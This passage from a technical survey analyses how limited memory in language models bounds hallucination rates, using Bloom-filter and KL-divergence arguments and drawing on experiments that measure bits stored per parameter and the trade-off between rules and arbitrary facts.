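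Wang and colleagues warn against equating adapter rank with B. Rank determines how many numbers training can adjust, but how much the model retains also depends on which parts of it the adapter modifies, the architecture and the training procedure. In the table, a sixteenfold increase in rank raises the highest number of bits only about fourfold, although the true peaks may lie between the tested loads. Guo and Li argue that, even without adapters, a language model's memory for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than its parameter count, partly because structured knowledge takes up much of its capacity. Without a separate measurement of B, the experiments can test the direction of the predicted effects but not the numerical bound.

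Rephrasing the questions caused errors that a lack of memory doesn't explain. With 512 facts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an error rate of 3.5% on direct questions, 15% on paraphrases and 19% on questions that expressed the relation differently. Since it answered almost all the direct questions correctly, it had stored the digits but couldn't always use them.

The test of derived answers also gave a mixed result. Sharing facts helped: the error rate was 56% when the answers to 28,672 questions came from 2,868 base facts, compared with 87% when every question had its own independent answer. But the error rate was only 45% for 8,192 independent facts, so it should have been below 45% for 2,868 base facts if the model had stored only those and derived the rest. The model probably learned many of the derived answers separately.

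*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* found the same basic effect with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. For a given model size, more training data led to a higher hallucination rate. The largest and longest-trained model still got about 5% of the facts in its training data wrong, even though it was trained on only 1% of the graph.

### Other accounts of hallucination as compression error

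Earlier work than this bound also attributed hallucinations to models compressing their training data, but it measured different things. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. For any model of limited complexity, the paper constructs a ground truth in which the correct answer to one input is a long, patternless string. The model cannot store the string, so it must fail on that input. This proves that an error exists but does not give an error rate.

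In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and Chlon (2025) calculate the minimum information that evidence in a prompt must supply to raise the probability of an event, such as a correct answer to a yes-or-no question, from q to p. This minimum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a yes-or-no event with probability p and one with probability q. Going from 10% to 95% takes at least 2.9 bits. In an experiment with four passages in every prompt, the hallucination rate fell by 17.6 percentage points when they raised the number of supporting passages from zero to three. The calculation applies to evidence in the prompt and places no limit on what a model can store in its parameters.

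Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, come closer to the memory bound but let some facts occur more often than others. They start from Kolmogorov's idea of describing data in two parts, a model and whatever the model leaves unexplained. A small model shortens this description most by capturing what recurs most often, so it should learn grammar first, then common facts, then rare ones.

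Pan and colleagues assume that the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to k^(−1/α), with α between 0 and 1, and that the prediction loss on each fact falls exponentially with the number of bits used to store it. With C bits of memory, the best allocation uses each bit where it lowers the average loss most. Storing a rare fact lowers the loss on few questions, so the best allocation stores nothing about facts below a certain frequency. The avoidable part of the loss is then proportional to C^(1−1/α). Pan and colleagues estimate that 1/α is between 1.35 and 1.5 for FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. At those values, doubling the memory reduces the avoidable loss by 22–29%.

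This result concerns prediction loss and doesn't directly give a rate of false answers. The sharp cut-off also depends on the assumed loss curve. If we count wrong answers instead, as Wang, Xu and Guo do, the error rate falls so steeply with the first small fraction of a bit spent on a fact that an ideal code gives every fact a little memory.

Pan and colleagues observed a frequency cut-off in practice when they trained models on synthetic biographies, some of which appeared far more often than others. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how many passes it made over the data. A fact that occurs 500 times isn't a singleton, so the missing-mass bound doesn't count it.

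## Telling facts from non-facts with limited memory

Wang and colleagues' bound applies to a model that must answer every question. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Guo and Li studied whether a model with too little memory could replace false answers with gaps by rejecting claims it isn't sure of. Their model scores claims from 0 to 1 instead of answering questions.

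The analysis assumes a closed world. Of u plausible claims, n chosen at random are true, and all n appear in the training data. Every other claim counts as false. A model with enough memory could therefore accept every fact and reject every other claim, so any errors in this setting come from limited memory.

### Bloom filters

Burton Bloom published a simple method for this task in 1970, now called the Bloom filter. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, such as the keys in a database, and it can save a program from searching a disk for keys that aren't there. It consists of a row of bits, all 0 at first. To add an item, the program uses hash functions to turn the item into several positions and sets those bits to 1. To check an item, it computes the item's positions and accepts the item if all of those bits are 1.

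A Bloom filter never rejects a member of the set, because nothing turns a member's bits back to 0. It accepts a non-member if members have set all of that non-member's bits to 1. With four hash functions and about 5.8 bits per member, it accepts 1 in 16 non-members.

Other filters get the same result with about 4 bits per true claim. One such filter uses a hash function to give every possible claim a random four-bit code. It stores the codes of the true claims in a retrieval structure like Dietzfelbinger and Pagh's, which returns an arbitrary code for any other claim. The filter accepts a claim if the returned code matches the claim's own code, which happens by chance for 1 in 16 false claims.

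When true claims are rare, a filter that accepts every true claim and 1 in 16 false ones needs at least about 4 bits per true claim. Suppose a filter accepts L of the u claims, including all n true ones. Without the filter, the true claims could be any n of the u claims. With it, they must be among the L accepted ones, which reduces the number of possibilities by a factor of at least (u/L)ⁿ. The filter must therefore contain at least n · log₂(u/L) bits. In the 1-in-16 case, u/L is about 16, which gives 4 bits per true claim. For a false-positive rate of q, the minimum is log₂(1/q) bits per true claim, a bound that Carter and co-authors proved in 1978.

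### The memory needed per fact

Guo and Li generalise this bound to scores between 0 and 1 and to models that also make mistakes about facts. Let P be the distribution of the scores that a model gives to facts, and Q the distribution of the scores it gives to non-facts. One first chooses how to measure errors on each group and how large the average errors may be. In the sparse limit, where n grows and n/u goes to zero, the theorem is

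memory per fact ≥ min KL(P ‖ Q)

The minimum is over all pairs of distributions that keep the errors within the chosen limits. A Bloom-type filter gives every fact a score of 1 and each non-fact a score of 1 with probability q, so its divergence is log₂(1/q), as before.

The order of P and Q matters because almost every claim is false, so we should expect a claim's score to follow Q by default. Memory is needed to move the scores of the n facts away from Q.

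By the data-processing inequality, the scores can't carry more information about which claims are true than the memory does. Now pick a claim at random, and let X be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Let S be its score and p = n/u the share of claims that are true. If the truth values of different claims were independent, all the scores together would carry at least u · I(X; S) bits. They aren't quite independent, because exactly n claims are true, but this lowers the total by at most half of log₂(8n), or 6.5 bits for 1,000 facts. Dividing by n gives

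memory per fact ≥ I(X; S)/p − log₂(8n)/(2n)

The mutual information depends on how far P and Q are from the mixture M = pP + (1 − p)Q, which is the distribution of scores over all claims:

I(X; S)/p = KL(P ‖ M) + ((1 − p)/p) · KL(Q ‖ M)

As true claims become rarer, M approaches Q, so KL(P ‖ M) approaches KL(P ‖ Q). When that limit is finite, KL(Q ‖ M) shrinks faster than p, so the other term vanishes and only the divergence in the theorem remains.

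Guo and Li show that this much memory is enough by using random lists, as in the argument for forced answers, but each list contains a score for every claim instead of an answer to every question.

They also prove that if only one pair of distributions reaches the minimum, every model that uses close to the minimum memory must have score distributions close to that pair. The theorem can therefore show what kind of errors a memory-efficient model makes, as well as how many.

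### One score for facts and for some non-facts

To find the best scores, one has to choose how to measure errors. Guo and Li mainly use log loss, which is closely related to the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. A score of x costs −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. Suppose the average loss may be at most a on facts and at most b on non-facts. Unless these limits are so loose that the model needs no memory, there is exactly one optimal solution:

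- Every fact gets the score x* = e^(−a).
- A fraction q of the non-facts gets the same score x*, where q = b / (−ln(1 − x*)).
- All other non-facts get a score of 0.

The model again needs log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. For example, limits of 0.105 on facts and 0.144 on non-facts give x* = 0.9 and q = 1/16, so the model needs 4 bits per fact. Conversely, a model that uses 4 bits per fact optimally gives 1 in 16 non-facts the same score as facts.

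If a model gives some non-facts a score of 0.3 but never gives that score to a fact, lowering those scores to 0 would reduce its loss without taking more memory. In an optimal model, non-facts therefore get either 0 or a score that facts also get. Guo and Li use calculus to show that spreading the facts over several scores is never worth the memory it takes. Under log loss, the model also cannot forget a fact completely, because giving a true claim a score of 0 makes the loss infinite.

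The common method of accepting only claims that score above some threshold can't remove these errors, because the false claims in the fraction q have exactly the same score, x*, as the facts. Any threshold therefore accepts both groups or rejects both. Telling them apart requires information beyond the score. If the model has used its memory optimally, that information has to come from outside its memory, for example from a document it looks up.

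Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, describe such errors as unwanted generalisation, in which a model extends its confidence in facts it has seen to claims it hasn't seen.

### Whether the errors are confident

In the abstract of their paper, Guo and Li conclude that the optimal strategy under limited memory is to assign high confidence to some non-facts. The fraction q depends only on the memory, but the score x* also depends on how much weight training gives to facts. If mistakes about facts have w times the weight of mistakes about non-facts, the total loss is smallest when

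x* = w / (w + q)

This is the share of facts among the claims with that score, counted with the training weights. With 4 bits per fact, it gives the following scores.

| Weight of facts relative to non-facts | Score of facts and of 1 in 16 non-facts |
|---|---|
| 4 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 94.1% |
| 1/4 | 80.0% |
| 1/364 | 4.2% |

The last row applies to birthdays if every possible claim counts equally, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The model then accepts about 23 false dates for every true one, so the correct score for an accepted date is about 4%. That is low confidence, even though the model still cannot separate the facts from the 1 in 16 non-facts it accepts.

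Xu and colleagues prove a related result for models whose scores are calibrated in the usual sense. If one claim in 365 is true, such a model can give a score of 0.9 or more to at most 0.03% of false claims, however little memory it has. A model with limited memory can therefore be calibrated over all claims and rarely give false ones high scores, but it then gives many facts low scores.

Guo and Li's conclusion about high confidence thus holds only if training forces the model to give facts high scores, for example by showing it equal numbers of true and false claims. Pretraining doesn't show a model labelled false claims, so the theorem doesn't determine which row of the table is closest to an actual chatbot.

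### Forgetting some of the facts

A model that only accepts or rejects claims can forget a fact at a finite cost. Let α be its recall and β its false-positive rate. Guo and Li show that in the sparse limit, for α above β,

memory per fact ≥ α log₂(α/β) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/(1 − β))

The bound holds for any decision method, including a chain of checks that ends in a score and a threshold. Guo and Li also describe a filter that reaches the bound for large sets of facts, but it is too slow to be useful.

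Xu and colleagues derive a shorter formula by leaving out a term that is usually small. If a model's scores carry R bits per fact about which claims are true, then in the sparse limit

β ≥ 2^(−(R + h(α))/α)

with h as in Fano's inequality. They state this in natural units, with e in place of 2. R counts only the information in the scores, so the bound also limits a model that has stored more about the facts than its scores reveal. It is weak when R is small. If R is zero, the scores don't distinguish facts from non-facts, so a recall of 50% must come with a false-positive rate of 50%, but the formula gives only 25%.

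With 4 bits per fact, the short and full formulas agree to within about 0.01 percentage points at the recall values below. The middle column shows a simpler approach, in which the model stores only a preselected set of facts and divides all its memory among them.

| Recall | False-positive rate if the model picks the facts in advance | Lowest possible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
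| 90% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.39% | 0.10% |

The best filter needs less memory because the facts it forgets aren't chosen in advance. In Guo and Li's construction, a hash function assigns every claim a random equation, and the filter accepts the claims whose equations its stored numbers satisfy. If the filter may forget half the facts, its numbers need to satisfy only half of the true claims' equations, and any half will do. Many more sets of numbers satisfy some half than satisfy one particular half, so a shorter list of numbers is enough. This saves h(α) bits per fact, or 1 bit at a recall of 50%.

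Forgetting half the facts therefore reduces the false-positive rate by a factor of 64 without any extra memory. Both options use the memory as efficiently as possible, so which is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The claim in Guo and Li's abstract that forgetting isn't optimal thus applies to log loss, not to every model that makes yes-or-no decisions.

However, a model has to be designed for lower recall from the start. Suppose a model has the optimal scores for log loss and 4 bits per fact, and its developers later decide that 50% recall is enough. All its facts have the same score, so they can only reject half of the claims with that score at random. This lowers the false-positive rate from 6.25% to 3.1%, whereas a filter designed for 50% recall would reach 0.10%. Guo and Li say that thresholding only moves a model along the boundary between memory and errors. Here,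 thresholding can't do that, and the model ends up with more errors than its memory requires.

### Whether eliminating false positives takes unlimited memory

If β is zero and α is not, the divergence in Guo and Li's bound is infinite. They conclude that a model can avoid all hallucinations only if it rejects everything or has unlimited memory, and that there can be no "reverse Bloom filter" that forgets some members but never accepts a non-member.

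This conclusion depends on the sparse limit, in which the number of false claims per fact grows without bound. A finite set of claims has finitely many subsets that could be the true ones, and a model that stores the right subset exactly makes no errors. If a share p of the claims is true, storing that subset takes about h(p)/p bits per fact, which is 9.95 bits when one claim in 365 is true.

The formula log₂(1/q) must therefore fail before q reaches zero. For a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it gives 9.97 bits, more than exact storage needs.

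Guo and Li's formula for I(X; S)/p, from before they take the limit, gives the correct amount for a finite share of true claims. For a model that accepts all the facts, one can write it as

memory per fact = h(p)/p − h(r)/r

where r is the share of accepted claims that are true. The first term is the memory needed to pick out the facts from all the claims, and the second is the memory needed to pick them out from the accepted ones. With q = 1/16, for example, the filter needs 3.97 bits per fact and accepts about 23 false claims for each true one. Finding the facts among these takes another 5.98 bits, which brings the total to 9.95. *ChainedFilter* (2023), a paper on data structures, has a "chain rule" for dividing any membership problem into smaller ones in this way without losing information.

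Guo and Li also give a simpler correction for small p. When the model accepts all the facts, the correction subtracts p(1/q − 1)/(2 ln 2) bits from log₂(1/q). The table compares the formulas for one true claim in 365.

| False-positive rate q | Sparse limit, log₂(1/q) | With the simple correction | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 4.00 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.64 | 6.45 | 6.46 |
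| 1 in 1,000 | 9.97 | 7.99 | 8.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.29 | below 0 | 9.73 |
| 0 | infinite | undefined | 9.95 |

The sparse limit is accurate when the model accepts many more false claims than true ones. The simple correction extends this range a little but fails when q is close to or below p. When q is 1 in 10,000, it gives a negative amount of memory. According to the full formula, a model with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 can eliminate all its remaining errors with another 3.5 bits per fact.

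For actual birthdays, the cost is lower still. Guo and Li's model allows any selection of true claims, so one person might have two birthdays and another none. If the model knows that everyone has exactly one, exact storage takes only 8.51 bits. Xu and colleagues prove a bound for full recall at any share of true claims,

β ≥ (2^(−R) − p)/(1 − p)

which reaches zero at the same 8.51 bits. For an arbitrary selection of claims this is too optimistic, since the full formula still requires a false-positive rate of about 0.15% at that point.

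The memory needed to eliminate errors grows as true claims become rarer, by about one bit per fact each time the number of claims doubles. Storing 10,000 random 13-digit numbers exactly takes about 31 bits each, and storing 15,145 random strings of 15 letters takes about 58 bits each. A filter that accepts 1 in 16 false claims needs about 4 bits per fact in both cases. A model with little memory to spare for such facts would therefore need many times more to eliminate the last errors, but still a finite amount.

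### Experiments on the shape of the errors

Guo and Li tested the predicted score distributions on small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Each training step used all the true strings and an equal number of new random strings labelled as false. They varied the weight on facts from a quarter to eight times the weight on non-facts.

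Most false strings scored near 0, but some scored as high as the true strings. This overlap was clearest when the true strings' scores were concentrated in a narrow range. When facts had a low weight, the scores of both groups spread out instead of gathering at the predicted points. Guo and Li attribute this to the architecture and to the function that produces the scores.

They also compared each model's scores with the optimum. From the model's average losses, they calculated the smallest divergence between scores for true and false strings that any model with those losses could have, and then measured the actual divergence. The actual divergence was typically about 12% higher. In one run with equal weights, the minimum was 1.61 bits per string and the actual value was 1.81. The minimum corresponds to a q of 33%, so these models had very little memory for the task.

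An excess of 12% is small, but models with a different kind of error can also come fairly close to the minimum. For example, a model might forget 10% of the facts and accept 10% of the non-facts, scoring everything it accepts at 0.9 and everything it rejects at 0.1. Its divergence would be 2.54 bits, 28% above the minimum of 1.98 bits for its losses. The percentages alone are therefore weaker evidence for the predicted shape than the overlap in the scores.

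Both numbers in the comparison come from the model's scores, so the experiment shows how efficiently a model arranges its scores but doesn't separately measure how many bits about the facts its parameters contain.

The models retained less information when training put more weight on facts, so the weight affected false positives more than the theorem alone would suggest. For a fixed memory, q shouldn't depend on the weight, but when Guo and Li gave facts four times the weight of non-facts, the minimum fell to 1.31 bits per string, which corresponds to a q of 40%. They therefore recommend that training emphasise rejecting non-facts.

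In a further test, they raised the share of true strings from 0.3% to 3% and then 30%. The scores still overlapped. With equal weights, the excess over the minimum was 12% at shares of 0.3% and 3% but rose to 40% at 30%, which they attribute to changes in how training proceeds. The sparse limit also fails at the 30% share. The measured divergence was 3.86 bits per string, but storing the whole selection exactly takes only 2.94. The divergence therefore no longer measures memory, and the 40% excess doesn't show that the model used its memory badly.

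Guo and Li also give 0.3% as the share of true strings in their main experiments. That would mean about 5 million possible strings, but they describe the set as all 26¹⁵ strings of 15 letters. The discrepancy hardly matters for the results, because at such high false-positive rates both 0.3% and the much smaller share implied by 26¹⁵ strings are close to the sparse limit.

Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 facts. The facts were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and real 13-digit ISBNs, which identify books, in others. They used small LoRA adapters, which stored far fewer bits per trainable parameter than the small transformers did. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum. A noticeable share of the false numbers again got scores as high as the true ones, although the distributions fitted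 the prediction less closely than those of the small transformers.

The excess was about the same for ISBNs as for random numbers. Guo and Li infer that what the model had learned in pretraining made fine-tuning faster without changing the trade-off between memory and errors. The comparison can't fully establish this, because the ratio of the actual divergence to the minimum could stay the same even if the model used prior knowledge to recognise real ISBNs. Its losses would fall, and both the minimum and the actual divergence would rise.

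Guo and Li made the false ISBNs by taking the first four digits from real ones, choosing the next eight at random and recalculating the final check digit. The publisher's code usually comes after the fourth digit, so a model that had learned the codes of large publishers could have identified some real ISBNs without having stored them.

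## How much memory models have for arbitrary facts

Both memory bounds take the number of bits per fact as given. In the sparse limit, a model with 4 bits per fact that accepts every true claim must also accept at least 1 in 16 false ones, and with 8 bits the minimum falls to 1 in 256. Several groups have measured how many bits a parameter can hold, but these measurements give only an upper limit on the memory a model has for arbitrary facts.

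### What counts as a stored bit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had one of 160 million possible names and a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. These attributes carry about 47.6 bits per person. The biographies also gave each person's work city, which adds no bits because it follows from the employer.

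Since the values are random, a model can predict them only by storing them, so the fall in its prediction loss shows how much it has stored. Suppose a model starts by giving each of 365 dates the same probability, for a loss of 8.51 bits per birthday. If it later gives every correct date a probability of 50%, its loss is 1 bit, and it has stored at least 7.51 bits per birthday. If it instead gives one date 50% for each person and spreads the rest evenly, but that date is correct only half the time, its average loss is about 5.25 bits, and the fall in loss shows only 3.26 stored bits per birthday. The rate-distortion function gives the same 3.26 bits for an error rate of 50%.

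For N people, Allen-Zhu and Li count

stored bits = N · (log₂ 160,000,000 − name loss) + N · (47.6 − attribute loss)

with both losses in bits per person. They include the loss on names and values but not on the surrounding wording. They also prove that, apart from small terms, the parameters need at least this many bits on average over random datasets. No such bound could hold for one fixed dataset, because a designer could build that dataset into the architecture.

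The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each fact appeared 1,000 times in their training data, usually in varied wording. The models that stored the most held between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. If the dataset contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned it almost perfectly. Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 8 after training had almost no effect on storage, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

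Allen-Zhu and Li also checked whether the models could use what they had stored. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The models could use most of their stored knowledge to answer questions, although accuracy fell by a factor of 1.2 in models filled to capacity. However, when every biography has only one wording, models can store nearly as many bits and still answer almost no questions about the people described.

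*How much do language models memorize?* trains models on random strings of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Nobody can compress such strings without already knowing them, so each bit that the trained model saves in compressing them is a bit it has stored. Maximum storage averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 for models with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added less than 10%.

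On ordinary text, the same method counts only the bits that a larger reference model, trained on much more data, cannot supply. This excludes grammar and other general patterns. Models memorised individual examples until they reached capacity. With still more data, they retained less about individual examples and learned more of the general patterns.

Guo and Li calculate how many bits a model stores using the scores it gives to true and false claims. They multiply the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two score distributions by the number of facts.

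| Experiment | What the models learned | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, from scratch | Invented biographies | 2 to 2.3 |
| *How much do language models memorize?*, from scratch | Random token strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Guo and Li, from scratch | Which letter strings are true | about 2 |
| Guo and Li, rank-2 adapter | Which 13-digit numbers are true | 0.27 |
| Guo and Li, rank-4 adapter | Which 13-digit numbers are true | 0.17 |

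The adapter results show that bits per parameter varies with the kind of training. A rank-4 adapter has twice as many parameters as a rank-2 adapter, but by these figures it stored only about 26% more. Guo and Li attribute the low values to the design of adapters, which make local adjustments to a frozen model and cannot reorganise it around a new table of facts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with made-up names and digits, the rank-4 adapter needed to store only about 0.002 bits per parameter to reach its accuracy.

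### More room than there are birthdays

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits. A birthday takes 8.51 bits, so the model could store about 235 billion birthdays, more than 25 times the number of living people. The work on the retrieval problem showed that a model that must always answer needs little memory for the names. If it should also reject most names it has never seen, a filter that accepts 1 in 16 of them takes another 4 bits per person, and the model could still store birthdays for about 160 billion people.

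A lack of capacity therefore doesn't explain why a large model gets a stranger's birthday wrong. But the figure of 2 bits comes from models that saw each fact 1,000 times. If one mention takes ten tokens, mentioning 235 billion birthdays that often would take 2,350 trillion tokens. *How much do language models memorize?* gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. That much text could mention only 1.5 billion birthdays 1,000 times each, even if it contained nothing else.

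There is indirect evidence for deployed models. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the year a little-known museum opened. He tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. This lets him estimate the sizes of closed models from their answers to within about a factor of three.

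Li takes a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier work rather than measuring it. A test of 1,400 questions also can't show how many bits a model has stored in total, because nobody knows how many similar facts it has retained. The results do support findings from smaller models. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicts factual knowledge better than the number in use. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as a mixture-of-experts model that used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

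Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did not know detectably more rare facts than older ones of the same size. Li concludes that better training methods compress skills such as reasoning but do not compress facts. But the same result could occur if all these models had spare capacity and training continued to devote a similar share of it to rare facts.

Even the largest models have gaps that a lack of capacity can't explain. Li reports that a model with 1.6 trillion parameters cannot reliably name the subfield and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. If there were ten million such researchers, storing these facts at 100 bits per researcher would take a billion bits, or 0.03% of the model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter.

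### Repetition and competing text

How much a model stores depends heavily on how often each fact appears in training. When Allen-Zhu and Li reduced exposures per fact from 1,000 to 100, storage fell from 2 bits per parameter to 1. Each appearance of a fact counts as one exposure, whatever the wording, so a single pass over a web-scale corpus may expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times.

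They then mixed the facts they wanted the model to learn with biographies of 100 million other people, which made up seven-eighths of the text. Each of these people appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. The last column below extrapolates the measured rates to a model with a trillion parameters, at least a thousand times larger than any used in the experiments.

| Appearances of each useful fact | Other seven-eighths of the text | Bits per parameter for useful facts | Birthdays per trillion parameters |
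|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 2 | 235 billion |
| 100 | none | 1 | 117 billion |
| 100 | rare biographies | 0.05 | 6 billion |
| 300 | rare biographies | 0.33 | 39 billion |
| 1,000 | rare biographies | 0.77 | 90 billion |
| 100 | a few biographies, repeated often | 1 | 117 billion |
| 100 | rare biographies, with useful text marked | 0.5 | 59 billion |

In the third row, the trillion-parameter model no longer has room for the birthdays of everyone alive. A typical stranger's birthday is also more like the rare biographies than the useful facts, because the web is unlikely to mention it 100 times. The models learned practically nothing from the rare biographies, even though the training text included them.

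For the last row, Allen-Zhu and Li put the same marker at the start of every useful biography, much as one could put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia article. The models were not told that the marker meant useful text, but their storage rose tenfold. With the marker and 300 exposures, they stored as much per parameter as they had with 100 exposures and no rare biographies. Training can therefore devote much more of a model's memory to certain facts without enlarging it.

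In Pan and colleagues' experiment with synthetic biographies, even the largest model did poorly on rare facts despite having ample capacity. Guo and Li report that this model, which had 253 million parameters, was only about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times. If each of the 400,000 profiles carried about 50 bits, as Allen-Zhu and Li's do, the full set would need 20 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 25 times as much.

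Repetition also makes models more likely to reproduce whole passages verbatim. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that this copying increases log-linearly with the number of duplicates in the training data, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Multiplying the number of duplicates by ten, for example, adds a roughly constant amount of copying. But copying a passage is different from answering a question about it, as the biographies with only one wording showed.

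### When accurate prediction requires memorisation

Developers use methods such as weight decay, dropout and early stopping to keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Guo and Li give this as one reason a model's memory for random facts is much smaller than its capacity. Several theories of learning bound the gap between a model's performance on training examples and on new ones by how much information the model holds about the training examples. By this reasoning, training methods that generalise well should discard such information when it does little to reduce the loss.

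However, discarding it can make predictions less accurate. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem from Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). If the data contain many kinds of rare cases, near-optimal prediction can require memorising the labels of cases that appear only a few times in the training set.

This is because something seen once in training may come up again. By an extension of the Good-Turing estimate, if n training examples contain N₂ facts that appear exactly twice, then facts that appear exactly once will make up about 2N₂/n of future questions. For a million examples with 60,000 facts that appear twice, this is 12%. If the facts are arbitrary and have many possible answers, a model that discards everything it saw only once will get nearly all of these questions wrong when it has to answer. Discarding these facts loses nothing if a rule supplies the answers.

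In 2021, Gavin Brown and co-authors constructed learning tasks in which a model must store a substantial amount of its training data, including details irrelevant to the task, to achieve high accuracy. A model therefore can't always minimise both its errors and the information it retains about its training examples. These are existence results, so they don't show how much a language model has to memorise.

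### Rules, arbitrary facts and a record of the training examples

Xu and colleagues divide the information that a model retains into three parts. In their setting, arbitrary facts and rules together determine everything that is true. For example, "Alice's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Carol" are arbitrary facts. The rule that a father's mother is a grandmother then implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. The training set S contains only some of the true statements. For the trained model W, they prove that

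I(W; S) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; B | Θ) + I(W; K | Z)

Here Θ stands for the rules, B for the arbitrary facts, Z for the list of all true statements, and K for the selection of those statements in the training set. The bar means "given". The equation follows from counting the model's information about the rules, then its information about the facts once the rules are known, and finally its information about the selection once all true statements are known.

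For instance, a model may be slightly more confident that Carol is Alice's grandmother if its training data included that statement than if it had to derive it. The extra confidence is evidence that the statement was in the training set, but it adds no information about the family. Xu and colleagues call this extra information about the training set excess memorisation and suggest that a model can discard it.

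Some of this record is useful, though, if the training set lacks some of the arbitrary facts. For example, the model with 1,000 questions needed 717 bits of it to abstain on exactly the 200 questions it hadn't seen answered.

Suppose I(W; S) is at most C bits and the model accepts all n₁ true arbitrary claims. Xu and colleagues prove that in the sparse limit its false-positive rate β on arbitrary claims satisfies

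β ≥ 2^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁)

The bound, again stated in natural units, combines the earlier minimum of log₂(1/β) bits per fact with minimum amounts of memory for the other two parts.

C_rule is the minimum for the rules. If there are M equally likely systems of rules, and someone who examines the model identifies the right one with an error probability of ε, Fano's inequality gives

C_rule = log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)

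C_gen is the minimum for the record of training examples. Let g be the average difference between the model's loss on true statements outside the training set and on those inside it, with losses between 0 and 1. For n statements inside and m outside,

C_gen = 2nm · max(n, m) · g² / ((n + m)² ln 2)

For example, a model with 5,000 bits of memory and 1,000 arbitrary facts to store would have a minimum false-positive rate of 2⁻⁵, or 3.1%, if it used all its memory for the facts. If it also has to identify the right one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely systems of rules, the rules take 1,000 bits and the minimum doubles to 6.25%. If the training set also contains 1,000 of 2,000 true statements and the gap g is 10 percentage points, C_gen is about 7 bits, which raises the minimum only to 6.3%. The actual record may take far more memory, because C_gen is only the minimum implied by the gap in losses.

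Learning rules can also increase the memory left for arbitrary facts. Suppose the same 1,000 bits of rules let the model derive 500 other statements that it would otherwise have to store at 4 bits each. Learning the rules then frees 2,000 bits, for a net gain of 1,000. The calculation above leaves out this gain because it keeps the number of arbitrary facts fixed.

The bound also does not determine how training divides the memory. Xu and colleagues cite work by Gu and co-authors (2025), who mixed random facts with data with a complex structure. The best division of a limited memory could shift abruptly as the proportions of the mixture changed.

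Xu and colleagues also analyse a simple learner with one adjustable number, the centre of a bell curve. It accepts every claim within a certain distance of that centre. Arbitrary facts cluster in one place and derived statements in another, so adding derived statements to the training data pulls the centre away from the arbitrary facts. Even with the best mixture of the two, a range wide enough to accept most true statements of both kinds also includes false claims. This error arises because a single centre cannot fit two clusters well, much as the trigram model cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", so it does not measure how many bits a language model lacks.

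### Experiments with relational facts

Xu and colleagues generated artificial networks of facts, like those about Alice's family, to test whether rules and facts compete in transformers. Each fact links two entities by a relation, and each rule combines two relations into a third. They trained transformers with roughly 0.7 million to 18 million parameters on all the arbitrary facts and some of the derived statements.

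For each model, they found the true statement, arbitrary or derived, that it gave the lowest probability. They then counted the false versions of arbitrary facts that were at least as probable as that statement. This is the number of false claims the model must accept to accept every true one.

One experiment used 24,704 arbitrary facts and 4,096 rules, and varied the share of derived statements in the training data from 25% to 95%. Small and medium-sized models generally accepted the fewest false claims at intermediate shares, while the share affected larger models less. Results were similar for a smaller network with 1,024 rules, where the larger models also derived unseen statements almost perfectly over a wider range of shares.

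Another experiment compared 16, 256 and 6,400 rules, keeping the numbers of arbitrary facts and derived training statements the same. Models of the same size generally accepted more false claims when there were 6,400 rules, and larger models again accepted fewer. This is the direction the joint bound predicts.

However, the results may have other causes. With equal numbers of arbitrary and derived statements, each rule has about 1,500 training examples when there are 16 rules but only about four when there are 6,400. With more rules, the models may have learned each one less well even if they had enough memory. The way errors are counted makes this problem worse, because a single derived statement with a very low probability lowers the threshold for all the arbitrary claims.

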